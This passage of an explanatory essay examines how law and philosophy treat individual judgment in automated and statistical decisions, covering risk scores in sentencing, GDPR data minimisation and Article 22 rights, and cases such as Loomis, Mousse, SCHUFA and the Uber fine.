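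People who favour using more information can also cite part of Taylor's case. ChoicePoint held her address, Social Security number and credit report, which would have told the two women apart, but its instant product did not use them. Mikhail's manager also knew too little. Rubel and colleagues conclude that people have a claim to information about the systems used to judge them, which does not require organisations to hold less data. Christoph wants organisations to collect less and delete more, and also to make their systems easier to challenge. Concern about power therefore supports limits on data, but it supports rights of access and correction at least as strongly.

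### Jorgensen's conditions for fair prediction

In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2021), Renée Jorgensen offers a more precise test for which facts to exclude. Police and courts use risk scores to decide whom to search, whom to release on bail and how long to imprison people, and Jorgensen asks whether this violates a person's right to individual treatment.

A more detailed score would not answer the complaint. Even if a court had enough data to fit a sentence to a defendant's exact combination of features, the sentence would still depend on what other people had done. "Personalization is not the point," Jorgensen writes. In *United States v. Shonubi* (1997), Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the country on eight trips, and prosecutors estimated the total amount from average seizures at the same airport. A federal appeals court sent the case back for resentencing because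 the statistics concerned drug trafficking generally and not Shonubi himself.

Other philosophers say such predictions fail to respect people as agents. They think the state should presume that citizens obey the law until their own conduct shows otherwise. Jorgensen accepts this presumption, but notes that it lapses once a court has convicted someone, so it cannot explain what might be wrong with risk scores at sentencing.

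She proposes instead that individual treatment is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of public law. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person, not only by the average results. Suppose the police stop a man every week because many of his neighbours have committed burglaries. A lower burglary rate does not justify this to him, because his neighbours' crimes do not weaken his claim against extra burdens.

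Jorgensen derives three conditions for any fact that police or courts use as a predictor. People must have control over it, with a real chance of avoiding it. They must be able to find out that the state uses it, and roughly how, so that they can act on that knowledge or press for change. If its use imposes extra burdens that some people cannot avoid, the benefits to those people must outweigh the burdens.

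The conditions exclude age, sex and race, which nobody chooses. They also exclude postcode, income, education, earlier contact with the police and how many of a person's acquaintances have arrest records. Jorgensen regards these as marks of injustice, and thinks it plainly unfair to expose people who have already suffered from an unjust distribution to a higher risk of wrongful punishment. She concludes that the right rules out the most common uses of predictive tools in setting bail and policing street crime.

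It also rules out unsupervised deep learning, in which a model searches large amounts of data for patterns that nobody specified. Such a model may find that a harmless habit correlates with arrest and count it against people who could not have known to avoid it. Jorgensen compares this to a retroactive law. She is more open to predicting white-collar crime, wage theft and financial fraud, where the suspects are usually well off and extra scrutiny is little more than a nuisance.

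Publishing predictors may lead people to game them, but Jorgensen argues that gaming does harm only when someone can easily change the predictor without changing what it is supposed to predict. Applicants who study for the American law school admission test also become better prepared for law school. Similarly, a tenant who pays her rent on time only to impress a lender has still made the payments.

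Jorgensen limits her conditions to criminal law, and a bank does not have the state's power to search or imprison. Applied to the loan example anyway, her conditions would exclude the applicant's district. They would probably allow the rent record, as long as the lender announced its use in advance and tenants could afford to pay on time.

### Article 5(1)(c), word by word

The GDPR's data minimization rule, Article 5(1)(c), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. The rule applies whether or not the person chose the fact that the data records.

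What this clause requires depends on the purpose, which the organisation must specify before it collects the data. According to Biega and Finck, European regulators consider "improving user experience" too vague, but a video service that promised personalized recommendations would very likely pass. A company can therefore meet this requirement largely by wording the purpose carefully. The purpose restricts the company more once it is written down. For example, a shop that collects addresses for billing may not use them to recommend products by location.

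Data are "relevant" if they have some bearing on the purpose. Biega and Finck imagine an online shop that asks for a customer's full date of birth to recommend products. Unless the recommendations depend on birth dates, as astrological ones would, the date is irrelevant, and the shop probably wants it for something else.

"Limited to what is necessary" means that an organisation must find the smallest amount of personal data that will serve its purpose and use no more. If anonymous data would give the same result, it should use them instead. The EU's earlier data protection directive was looser and prohibited only "excessive" data. Biega and Finck add that the principle concerns the kind of data as well as the quantity, so an organisation should also keep sensitive data to a minimum and remove names where it can.

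"Adequate" can set an upper limit too, because it excludes data unsuited to the purpose, but it can also set a minimum. Models often make more mistakes about groups that are rare in their training data, and Biega and Finck argue that adequacy may then require an organisation to process more data. On this reading, a lender that scores people only by district could breach the minimization principle by using too little data. The text does not specify how much data is enough.

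Article 5 also requires fairness and accuracy, without ranking them above or below minimization. Accuracy can require new data, since a profile built from old purchases goes out of date as a customer's tastes change. Fairness can require more data, because collecting less may make the results much worse for some people even when it barely affects average performance. Biega and Finck conclude that organisations must respect all three principles together, and that data collected for fairness or accuracy can count as necessary.

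### Titles on a train ticket

In January 2025, the CJEU applied the word "necessary" to an ordinary web form in *Mousse*. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required customers to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which rejected the complaint because businesses customarily address customers by title. Mousse took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the CJEU how to interpret the GDPR.

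In *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), the CJEU considered two grounds on which a company may process data without consent. The first is that the contract requires it. The data must be objectively indispensable to something the contract provides, not just useful or mentioned in the contract. The court accepted that selling a train journey involves writing politely to the customer. But SNCF Connect could use a greeting that does not depend on gender, and a customer who ticked the wrong box would apparently get the same journey.

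SNCF Connect also said that it needed the information for night trains, which have carriages reserved for one gender, and to help disabled passengers. The court replied that the company could limit the question to customers who wanted those services, and that asking everyone was disproportionate and so contrary to data minimization.

The second ground is the company's legitimate interests, such as marketing. The court thought first names and surnames would be enough to personalize a message. It gave no weight to custom, and told the French court to consider the risk of discrimination based on gender identity. The company also could not defend asking for titles by saying that customers had a right to object later. According to the Conseil d'État's *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*, the French court then annulled the CNIL's decision and ruled that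 customers must be free to leave out their title.

*Mousse* was a fairly easy case because the titles contributed almost nothing to the service. The CJEU's general test is whether an organisation could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively by less intrusive means. Under this test, a lender should not read a year of bank statements if a landlord's one-line confirmation would be just as informative. The test is less helpful if the statements would improve the lender's forecasts by 1%, because someone would then have to decide whether that improvement justified the intrusion.

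### When unchosen facts matter

Many of the facts that predict what people will do are at least partly outside their choice. A clean rent record depends on wages and health as well as on care with money. Jorgensen admits that a tool restricted to the inputs she permits may predict too poorly to justify its use. In criminal law, she can accept that and give up the tool.

That answer works because a court that knows too little about a person should normally leave them at liberty. But a lender that knows too little about an applicant refuses the loan. If the lender could use only facts wholly within the applicant's control, it might have to drop both income and the rent record, and the 800 good payers would again be refused. The control condition is therefore much more attractive when a lack of information helps the person, as in a search for welfare fraud, than when it hurts them, as in an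 application for welfare.

Facts people didn't choose can also excuse what they did. Suppose the tenant had missed two months' rent because asthma kept her off work. A lender that isn't allowed to learn about her health sees the missed payments but not the reason. Courts face the same problem with mitigating evidence, such as an abusive childhood.

Defenders of limits could reply that decision-makers may use an unchosen fact to reduce someone's burdens but never to add to them. This rule would fit Jorgensen's reasons, although she is wary of a similar use of risk scores. If courts used low scores only to release people or shorten sentences, she warns, the benefits would go to people without the marks of disadvantage, and the public might then lose interest in those left behind. Excusing someone because of hardship instead helps people who have those marks.

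A fact that excuses a missed payment can also predict another. Asthma explains why the tenant missed her rent, but it may also mean that she will miss more work. Once the lender knows she has asthma, she loses the protection Roberts describes and must trust the lender to use the information only in her favour.

### When systems infer what nobody told them

An organisation can also work out facts that it never collected. Biega and Finck note that researchers have inferred political convictions, sexual preferences and personality traits from sources such as social media and film ratings. Hinsch pointed out that proxies can reveal a trait even when an organisation has withheld it from a model.

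This weakens Roberts's argument, since a lender that never asked about asthma may still detect it in purchase records. It also poses a problem for contextual integrity. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms for a piece of data are enough to govern what someone infers from it. She thinks her theory can handle that question, but finds raw signals such as mouse clicks and GPS coordinates harder. These seem meaningless on their own, so no norm governs their flow, but a company can combine them into something revealing.

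One response is to hide the proxies as well. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues, in a paper summarized in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Award-Winning Papers*, that a rule that hides a trait will fail unless it also hides certain proxies for it, and he offers questions for identifying them. But many proxies also carry useful information. A record of purchases may reveal both that the tenant has asthma and that she lives within her means.

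In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European data protection law gives people much weaker rights over what organisations infer about them than over the data they supply. They propose a right covering high-risk inferences, meaning those that threaten a person's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions.

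Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable. Suppose the lender infers from the tenant's purchases that she has asthma and raises her estimated risk. The lender might be able to show that the inference is usually correct and that people with asthma miss more payments, but it would still have to justify searching her purchases for signs of illness and making illness a reason to refuse credit.

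Unlike a limit on collection, this gives the tenant some protection even if the lender already has her data. It also requires more of the lender than accuracy. But the proposal does not define what counts as acceptable. The lender might argue that any reliable sign of default is a fair reason to refuse a loan, and a regulator who disagreed would have to explain which signs are not and why.

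## The case from sentencing: hearing a person's circumstances

A right to reasonable inferences might stop the lender from holding the tenant's asthma against her, but it would not give her a chance to explain that asthma was why she missed two months' rent. Advocates of a hearing care most about this chance. They think judging someone as an individual means weighing her character, her reasons and the circumstances in which she acted.

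Courts have developed this view furthest in criminal sentencing. A lender mainly wants to know what an applicant will do. A judge passing sentence also has to decide how much the defendant is to blame for what he has already done, and one fact can affect the two judgments in opposite ways. Teenagers reoffend more often than older people, so being young raises a defendant's predicted risk. But a 14-year-old has less self-control than an adult and little say over where he lives, which makes him less to blame. Improving the forecast would not help the judge decide which of these should count for more.

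In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) explains that a forecast leaves out a person's own choices. Suppose 99% of the people at a concert got in without a ticket, and a court convicts one of them on that figure alone. The court is probably right. But if he did buy a ticket, that choice made no difference, because the court punished him for what the others did. Adding his age and address would change the percentage, but the court would still know nothing about what he did at the door. Geddes does not conclude that judges should give up algorithms, and she warns against nostalgia for the old picture of a freely choosing individual, since crime has social causes that no study of one defendant will reveal.

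### What judges must be free to consider

In 1949 a U.S. sentencing judge could consider almost anything. In *Williams v. New York*, which the Supreme Court decided that year, a jury had convicted a man of a murder during a burglary and recommended life imprisonment, but the judge sentenced him to death after reading a probation report. The report linked him to thirty other burglaries, for which he had no convictions, and described him as having "a morbid sexuality". He had no chance to cross-examine the people who supplied this information, though his lawyers did not dispute it.

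The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that strict rules of evidence suit a trial, where the only issue is guilt, but that a judge choosing a punishment needs "the fullest information possible" about the defendant's life. The justices believed that studying offenders' lives had generally led to milder punishments and earlier release, although in this case it had led to a death sentence that the jury did not want.

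*Williams* allowed judges to individualize a sentence but did not require it. The U.S. Supreme Court imposed that requirement in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). James Woodson had been drinking heavily on the day of a robbery in which a shop cashier died. According to the prosecution's evidence, Luby Waxton hit him in the face and threatened to kill him to make him come along, and Woodson stayed in the car as a lookout during the shooting. North Carolina made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder, which included any killing during a robbery. Once the jury had convicted him, nobody could consider the threat or his part in the crime.

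The leading opinion, by three justices, found three faults in the law. Americans had long rejected automatic death sentences, and juries had often acquitted people they believed guilty rather than see them hanged. The law also still let juries choose arbitrarily who died through their decisions about whom to convict, with no standards to guide them and no way for a higher court to check those decisions. Finally, it treated everyone convicted of the crime as part of "a faceless, undifferentiated mass" and left no room for compassion.

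Ohio tried to avoid both automatic and unguided death sentences by listing the circumstances that would decide the sentence. A judge had to impose death if any of seven aggravating circumstances applied and none of three mitigating ones did. This worked much like a scoring model with ten fixed inputs. Sandra Lockett, who had waited in a car while others carried out a fatal robbery, wanted the judge to consider her age, her record, her minor role and the fact that she had not meant anyone to die. None of these was a listed mitigating circumstance. In *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned her death sentence. The leading opinion held that, in nearly all capital cases, the judge or jury must be free to consider "any aspect of a defendant's character or record" that the defendant offers as a reason for mercy, along with the circumstances of the offence.

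*Lockett* and *Williams* both allow more information into sentencing. But under *Lockett* the defendant chooses what to reveal, in the hope of a lighter sentence, whereas in *Williams* officials decided what to collect and the judge used it against the defendant. A defendant could reasonably want the kind of hearing *Lockett* provides and still object to an investigation like the one in *Williams*.

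The U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) extended the requirement from death sentences to life without parole for people under 18. The case involved two boys who were 14 when they took part in killings. One, Kuntrell Jackson, learned on the way to a robbery that another boy was carrying a shotgun, and he waited outside for part of the robbery. The other boy shot the shop clerk. State law gave Jackson's judge no alternative to life without parole.

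The justices held that a judge must be able to consider a young defendant's immaturity, his home life, his part in the crime and any pressure from family or friends. A mandatory sentence gives the same punishment to a 14-year-old and a 17-year-old, to the shooter and the accomplice, and to children from stable and abusive homes. It also punishes a child more than an adult, because the child will spend more years in prison.

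In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), a defendant argued that a judge should have to find a young offender permanently incorrigible before imposing life without parole. The majority disagreed and held that discretion to choose a lesser sentence was enough (Markham, 2021, *Case Summary*). Justice Sotomayor (2021) objected that a judge could then impose life without parole without ever deciding, even implicitly, whether the child was one of the rare offenders who might deserve it. A right to present one's circumstances protects a person much less if the decision-maker need not reach any conclusion about them.

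These rights are also narrow. The *Lockett* opinion states that individualized sentencing outside capital cases rests on legislation rather than the Constitution, and leaves open whether legislatures may set mandatory minimum sentences for other crimes. According to Cen and Raghavan, the law professor William Berry would extend the right to every felony, because a person can lose the vote, a home and a job over a conviction long after the sentence ends.

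### The case for uniform rules

A judge who is free to consider any circumstance can be swayed by irrelevant ones. In 1972, four years before *Woodson*, the Supreme Court struck down death sentences in *Furman v. Georgia* because juries were choosing without standards. One justice called the system "pregnant with discrimination", and another found no meaningful way to distinguish the few people sentenced to death from the many who were not. North Carolina adopted its automatic death sentence in response. Mandatory minimum sentences for other crimes spread in the 1970s, also to make punishment more consistent and predictable.

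Consistency matters to defendants too. If two people with similar lives commit the same robbery, one should not get five more years because he had a harsher judge or a less articulate lawyer. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in *Woodson*, argued that the decision itself created this sort of unfairness, because a man sentenced to death in North Carolina would now live, while a man convicted on identical evidence in Florida, where juries heard mitigating facts, could still be executed.

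The main reply is that a mandatory rule often moves discretion to someone else. If the sentence follows automatically from the charge, the prosecutor who chooses the charge also chooses the sentence. Berry argues, as Cen and Raghavan report, that prosecutors can then threaten defendants with excessive charges to obtain easy guilty pleas, and that they make these choices in secret and answer to almost nobody. In *Woodson*, for example, Leonard Tucker, who went into the shop with Waxton, pleaded guilty to lesser offences and got a prison term. Waxton asked for the same deal, but the prosecutor refused without giving a reason, and because of that refusal Waxton was sentenced to death under the supposedly uniform law.

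The states in *Miller* argued that courts and prosecutors already considered a child's age when deciding whether to try him as an adult. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the court replied that many states make the transfer to adult court automatic or leave it to the prosecutor.

This reply shows that mandatory rules can produce inconsistent results, but not that judges are more consistent. A judge does decide in open court and usually gives reasons that a higher court can review, which is an advantage over private plea negotiation. Whether judges decide better when they know more about a person is partly an empirical question, and some of the evidence is discouraging.

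### A risk score in the courtroom

Risk scores seem both consistent and attentive to the person, because they apply one formula to each defendant's own record. Eric Loomis challenged the use of such a score in his sentencing before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and to using a car without its owner's consent.

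The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS draws on a defendant's criminal file and an interview, and rates three kinds of risk from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision. Yet the report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison.

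Loomis argued that the judge had violated his right to due process in three ways. He said that he could not check the accuracy of the scores because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, that his sentence was not individual because the scores described a group, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

On secrecy, the court noted that the report listed 21 questions and answers about him, such as his number of arrests (12), and that he could dispute any of them. He still could not see how much each answer counted, the same obstacle SCHUFA's customers faced. The court also accepted that including sex served the nondiscriminatory purpose of making the scores more accurate.

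The court took the group-data argument more seriously. It agreed that COMPAS compares a person with people who have similar histories and does not predict that particular person's chance of reoffending. A sentence based mainly on such a score might therefore violate due process. Loomis lost because the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without the scores.

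The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. As Daly (2019), in *Artificial Administration in Action*, notes, a judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must warn the judge that

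- the company keeps its method secret;
- nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool needs constant checking as populations change.

Daly reads the decision as an attempt to let statistics inform moral judgment without overriding it. It is hard to see how this would work in practice. There is little point in showing a judge a score that never changes a sentence, but a score that does change one has helped to decide how long someone spends in prison, which the court said it must not do. In ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, the law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly observes that, other things being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence much less likely regardless of the warnings.

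### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan think the Wisconsin court relied too heavily on accuracy, which is an average over many people. A 2010 California study, which the court cited, gave COMPAS's general reoffending scale a value of 0.70 on a standard test. This means that the scale scores a randomly chosen person who reoffended higher than a randomly chosen person who did not about 70% of the time. That is useful to a prison service planning for thousands of people, but a judge cannot use it to determine whether Loomis was one of the people the scale gets wrong.

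They propose a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. A decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits a person merely because it works well on average. Before applying the rule, the decision-maker must take enough care to exclude the possibility that this person is an exception. How much care is enough depends on the harm the decision might do.

A person can be an exception for many reasons. She may belong to a type that is rare in the training data, or the model may be too simple to capture a pattern that affects her. Its developer may have trained it in one country and sold it in another. The fact that sets her apart may also be missing from the file, as with the tenant's broken heating. Cen and Raghavan add that an algorithm's mistakes can be worse than a person's because many organisations may use the same algorithm. If a popular screening program misreads an applicant's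 résumé, she can be rejected by every employer that uses it instead of just one.

Their test weighs individualization and both reducible and irreducible uncertainty against harm. The greater the possible harm, the more individualization and certainty the decision-maker needs before it may act against someone.

A rule can use every available fact about a person and still leave too much doubt, so individualization is not enough. Cen and Raghavan imagine an official who must decide at a baby's birth whether to confine it for life, based on a prediction of whether it will one day commit murder. Even if the official knew everything about the newborn, most people would reject the confinement, because so much of what will shape the child has not happened yet. Past data have a similar gap. A college never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, so more detail about a new applicant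 cannot show whether students like her were wrongly turned away.

A person can claim the right without proving that the decision was mistaken. A defendant who is refused bail cannot show that he would have returned for trial, because he was never released, but he can show that the judge had poor grounds for keeping him in jail. A judge who tossed a coin would get some decisions right, but the method would still be unacceptable. A careful decision-maker may respect the right and still be wrong. The right also does not let a person escape a decision just by calling herself an exception.

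Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure borrowed from American employment discrimination law. The person would first show that the decision-maker had neglected harm, individualization or uncertainty. The decision-maker could answer that doing better would take too many resources or harm other people disproportionately. The person could then win by describing a workable alternative.

Their framework does not specify how much certainty a given harm requires. This matters in the loan example, where the lender refuses 400 people without clean rent records, though 230 of them would repay. If a court decided that refusing a loan is harmful enough to require 80% certainty that the person will default, the lender could refuse none of the 400, whose estimated risk is 42.5%. Lending to them all would lose about 733 units, more than the 400 it earns on everyone else, and the lender would probably stop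 lending in the district. In a criminal court, by contrast, leaving someone at liberty when in doubt is a familiar principle, though it also harms future victims. The right fits sentencing better than credit, unless the lender can meet it cheaply by listening to the people it is about to refuse.

### Punishing only what a person has done

Sabera (2025), in *Beyond “Fairness”*, rejects predictive sentencing altogether. She starts from negative retributivism, the theory that the state may punish only the guilty, and never more than their crimes deserve. On this theory, worse crimes must also receive harsher punishments.

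Sabera combines this theory with Eidelson's view that treating people as individuals means respecting their autonomy. A judge should recognise that a defendant's past choices were the defendant's own and that he can reflect on his impulses and control them in future. If the judge adds two years because a score predicts another crime, the defendant serves those years for something he has not done and may decide not to do, however accurate or unbiased the score is.

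She considers Jorgensen's fairness conditions insufficient for this reason, and doubts that anyone can separate the predictors people control from those they do not. COMPAS includes questions about a defendant's associates and how often he feels discouraged. Someone who grew up in a poor area with a badly funded school is more likely to have friends with arrest records and to feel discouraged, though both may seem personal.

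The argument is stronger against adding punishment beyond what a crime deserves than against using predictions below that limit. Suppose a crime deserves at most seven years, and a judge gives four years to a defendant with a low risk score and six to one with a high score. Neither man gets more than he deserves. Sabera accepts that negative retributivism allows some forward-looking considerations, so she needs a further reason to exclude risk scores below the limit. One possible reason is that the second man serves two extra years because of how other people behaved, which is the complaint Loomis made.

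Preventive detention also poses a problem for her view. She would allow it in rare cases when someone's own actions show that he poses a grave danger, and suggests that a person can deserve detention for posing such a danger. But a judgment that someone is dangerous is a prediction, even when it is based on what he did. Her argument is stronger when she says that many of these people have already committed a crime, such as preparing an armed robbery. In all other cases, she would not use predictions about individuals. She would instead use algorithms to study the causes of crime, so that governments can reduce it through policies such as education.

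Background facts can affect how much punishment a person deserves. Waxton's threat made Woodson less blameworthy, so a judge who wanted to punish him no more than he deserved had to know about it. The thirty unproven burglaries in *Williams* were different because they gave the judge a reason to punish the man for crimes no jury had considered.

### What a hearing costs in privacy

For most defendants, a probation officer gathers the facts for the hearing in a pre-sentence report. The *Williams* opinion describes a suggested form for these reports, which the office that administers the US federal courts circulated in 1943. Its thirteen headings included family history, home and neighbourhood, religion, interests, physical and mental health, and employment. Collecting "the fullest information possible" about a defendant in this way is nearly the opposite of data minimization.

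For a long time, defendants had no guarantee of seeing the reports that officials wrote about them for sentencing. In *Gregg v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court noted that the federal rules gave defendants no right to read these reports, which could contain hearsay and facts unrelated to the crime. But in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), it overturned a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on information that the defendant had no chance "to deny or explain". A Wisconsin appeals court applied the same reasoning to lesser sentences in 1989, explaining that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a report about him.

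Letting defendants read the report helps them correct errors, but it does not make the report less intrusive. Judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and probation staff may read it, and parts of it can become public if the case is appealed. The *Miller* opinion, which anyone can read, describes Evan Miller's suicide attempts, his mother's addictions and his stepfather's abuse. Miller had a strong reason to put these facts forward because they helped him, but the opinion also describes the illness of his mother, who was not on trial.

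Canada's Gladue reports go further into family history. The Criminal Code tells judges to consider alternatives to prison for all offenders, with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders. In *R. v. Gladue* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada read this as requiring judges to consider the background factors that may have brought an Indigenous person before the court, and the sanctions that suit the person's heritage and community. A Gladue report writer typically interviews the offender and relatives about poverty, addiction, violence, time in foster care, and the residential schools that separated generations of Indigenous children from their families. The judge and the lawyers on both sides receive the report. The judge may quote it in a published decision, and prison authorities may later use it.

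A Gladue report can explain the life behind a criminal record, which only lists offences. But preparing one means asking relatives to revisit painful experiences for the sake of somebody else's sentence, and a reader assessing risk may see the same facts as warning signs. In *R. v. Ipeelee* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada held that offenders need not prove that their background caused the crime. This makes it easier for them to have their background considered, but judges must still decide how much it should matter.

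The effect of these reports on sentences is uncertain. When the court decided *Gladue*, Indigenous people made up about 3% of Canada's population and 12% of its federal prisoners. By 2022 they were about 5% of the population and nearly a third of federal prisoners. The reports have not solved the problem they were meant to address, but they may still have some effect, because policing, charging and poverty also determine who goes to prison. Many eligible offenders never get a full report, since funding and the supply of trained writers vary between provinces. Comparing offenders with and without full reports is also unreliable, because courts are more likely to order a report when prison is a serious possibility.

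### Who should get a report?

If a full report takes time and intrudes on a defendant's privacy, courts need a way to decide who gets one. England and Wales had a political dispute over this in 2025. The law already required courts to obtain a pre-sentence report before choosing a prison or community sentence, unless they thought it unnecessary. In March the Sentencing Council, an independent body that writes guidelines for judges, published a list of defendants for whom a report would normally be necessary. It included people facing their first prison sentence, young adults, women, primary carers, and people from ethnic, cultural or faith minorities.

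The Council argued that a report only gives the judge more information, and that better information might help address unexplained differences in sentencing between ethnic groups. Critics in Parliament called the guideline "two-tier" justice, because a report can lead a judge to choose a community sentence over prison. The justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, objected that access to a report should not depend on race or religion. The Council suspended the guideline the day before it was due to take effect.

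Parliament then passed the Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025, which became law in June. The Act bars the Council from framing guidelines on these reports by reference to offenders' personal characteristics, including race, religion or belief, and cultural background. Judges may still order a report for any defendant whose case needs one.

Both sides accepted that reports are useful but disagreed about using a group average to decide who gets an individual hearing. The Council had a plausible reason to think that judges know less, on average, about the lives of minority defendants. But a white defendant who grew up in foster care may need a report more than a minority defendant from a comfortable home, and a list based on ethnicity does not reflect that difference. Ordering reports by default for everyone facing a first prison sentence would avoid this problem, because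 the default depends on the sentence the person faces. It would also require enough probation officers to write the reports.

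## Article 22 and the right to human review

Most people who are refused a loan or blocked from work by software never meet anyone who could change the outcome. Article 22 of the GDPR gives some of them limited protection. It restricts decisions made by software alone, and in many cases it lets the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and dispute the result.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. An EU directive extended the rule beyond the courts in 1995, and the GDPR has kept it since 2018.

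### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 applies only when an organisation makes a decision about a person solely by automated processing, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on that person. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect because it changes someone's rights. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 therefore applies to the lender in the loan example if its software refuses the 400 applicants without clean rent records and nobody looks at their files.

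A lender cannot avoid Article 22 by employing someone to approve whatever the software proposes. In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Many arrangements are hard to classify under this test. A loan officer who reads 200 files a day and departs from the score in two of them has some influence, but it is debatable whether that influence is meaningful.

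A solely automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender would normally rely on the contract. Banks made loans for centuries without software, so an applicant could argue that automation is convenient rather than necessary. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) notes that an equally effective human alternative can currently count against the organisation on this point.

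An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a statute instead, the statute must provide suitable safeguards.

The rule is stricter for special category data, which an organization may use in these decisions only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. The lender could not justify putting the tenant's asthma diagnosis into its model by arguing that the loan contract required it, even if the diagnosis would improve her score.

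Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain automated decisions, which could mean that a person has to object before it protects her. The data protection authorities read it as a prohibition, and the CJEU agreed in its SCHUFA judgment. Under a prohibition, a lender that automates such a decision without a valid exception breaks the law even if nobody complains, which matters for people who don't know that software judged them. But Krištofík points out in *The Role of Privacy in the Establishment of the Right* that the parallel EU rule for police is an explicit prohibition, while the GDPR version in practice mostly sets conditions for automating lawfully.

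### What a reviewer can add

Krištofík also considers why a second decision should be better than the first. If the person has brought new facts, the organisation could run the same software again with those facts included. If she has none and wants a second opinion, a different algorithm could give one, but an organisation with a better algorithm should have used it from the start. The remaining option is a human reviewer, who is too slow to decide every case but can deal with the ones people contest.

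In the loan example, the value of human review depends almost entirely on new facts. Suppose a reviewer reopens the 400 refusals with the same files that the model used. He sees 400 people with an estimated risk of 42.5% and has no way to tell them apart. If he approves 100 of them out of sympathy, about 57 will repay and 43 will default, and the lender will lose roughly 183 units. Now suppose 60 of the refused tenants send letters showing that they withheld rent over repairs, and tenants with such letters default at a rate of 10%. If he approves those 60, 54 will repay and the lender will earn 20 units, because the tenants supplied information the lender did not have. A reviewer with only the old file can still catch a typing error or a record that belongs to someone else, but he needs some reason to suspect it. How often human overrides improve on a model's predictions is a separate empirical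 question.

Contesting a score therefore usually means handing over more personal data. Data minimization permits this because the lender now has a specific purpose, deciding the tenant's objection, and her letters are adequate and relevant for it. But the principle limits how much the lender may ask for and what it may do with the letters later. For example, the lender should not keep them indefinitely in case they predict something.

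The burden of disclosure still falls unevenly. An applicant with a clean record gets her loan after revealing one fact, while the tenant has to describe a quarrel with her landlord and show a reviewer her savings account. If she missed the rent because of asthma, she must disclose that too. The special category rule in Article 22 covers only automated decisions, but a human reviewer also needs a legal ground for using health data, and the obvious one is explicit consent. It is hard for her to withhold consent if she expects a refusal without it.

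### Credit scores and the duty to explain

People cannot effectively contest a score without knowing who produced it and what counted against them. The woman in the SCHUFA case was refused a loan and received no explanation. SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because it supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

The CJEU rejected this in December 2023. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and in this case a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Otherwise the applicant would have had rights only against the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores. The ruling closes that gap but makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use the scores. The same score can be a decision when one bank follows it automatically, but only information when another bank gives it little weight.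 In Germany, this distinction also affects whether the exclusions in § 37a apply directly.

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its result. In February 2025 the CJEU held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this guidance three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to comply.

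Such an explanation can also reduce how much a person has to reveal. If the lender tells the tenant that a clean rent record would have lowered her estimated risk from 42.5% to 5%, she knows to send the letters about the heating. Otherwise she might send her payslips, her tax return and a reference from her employer, and the lender would collect data that has nothing to do with the problem.

### Uber's blocked drivers

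The largest penalty under Article 22 concerns work rather than credit. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), summarises the decision. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked.

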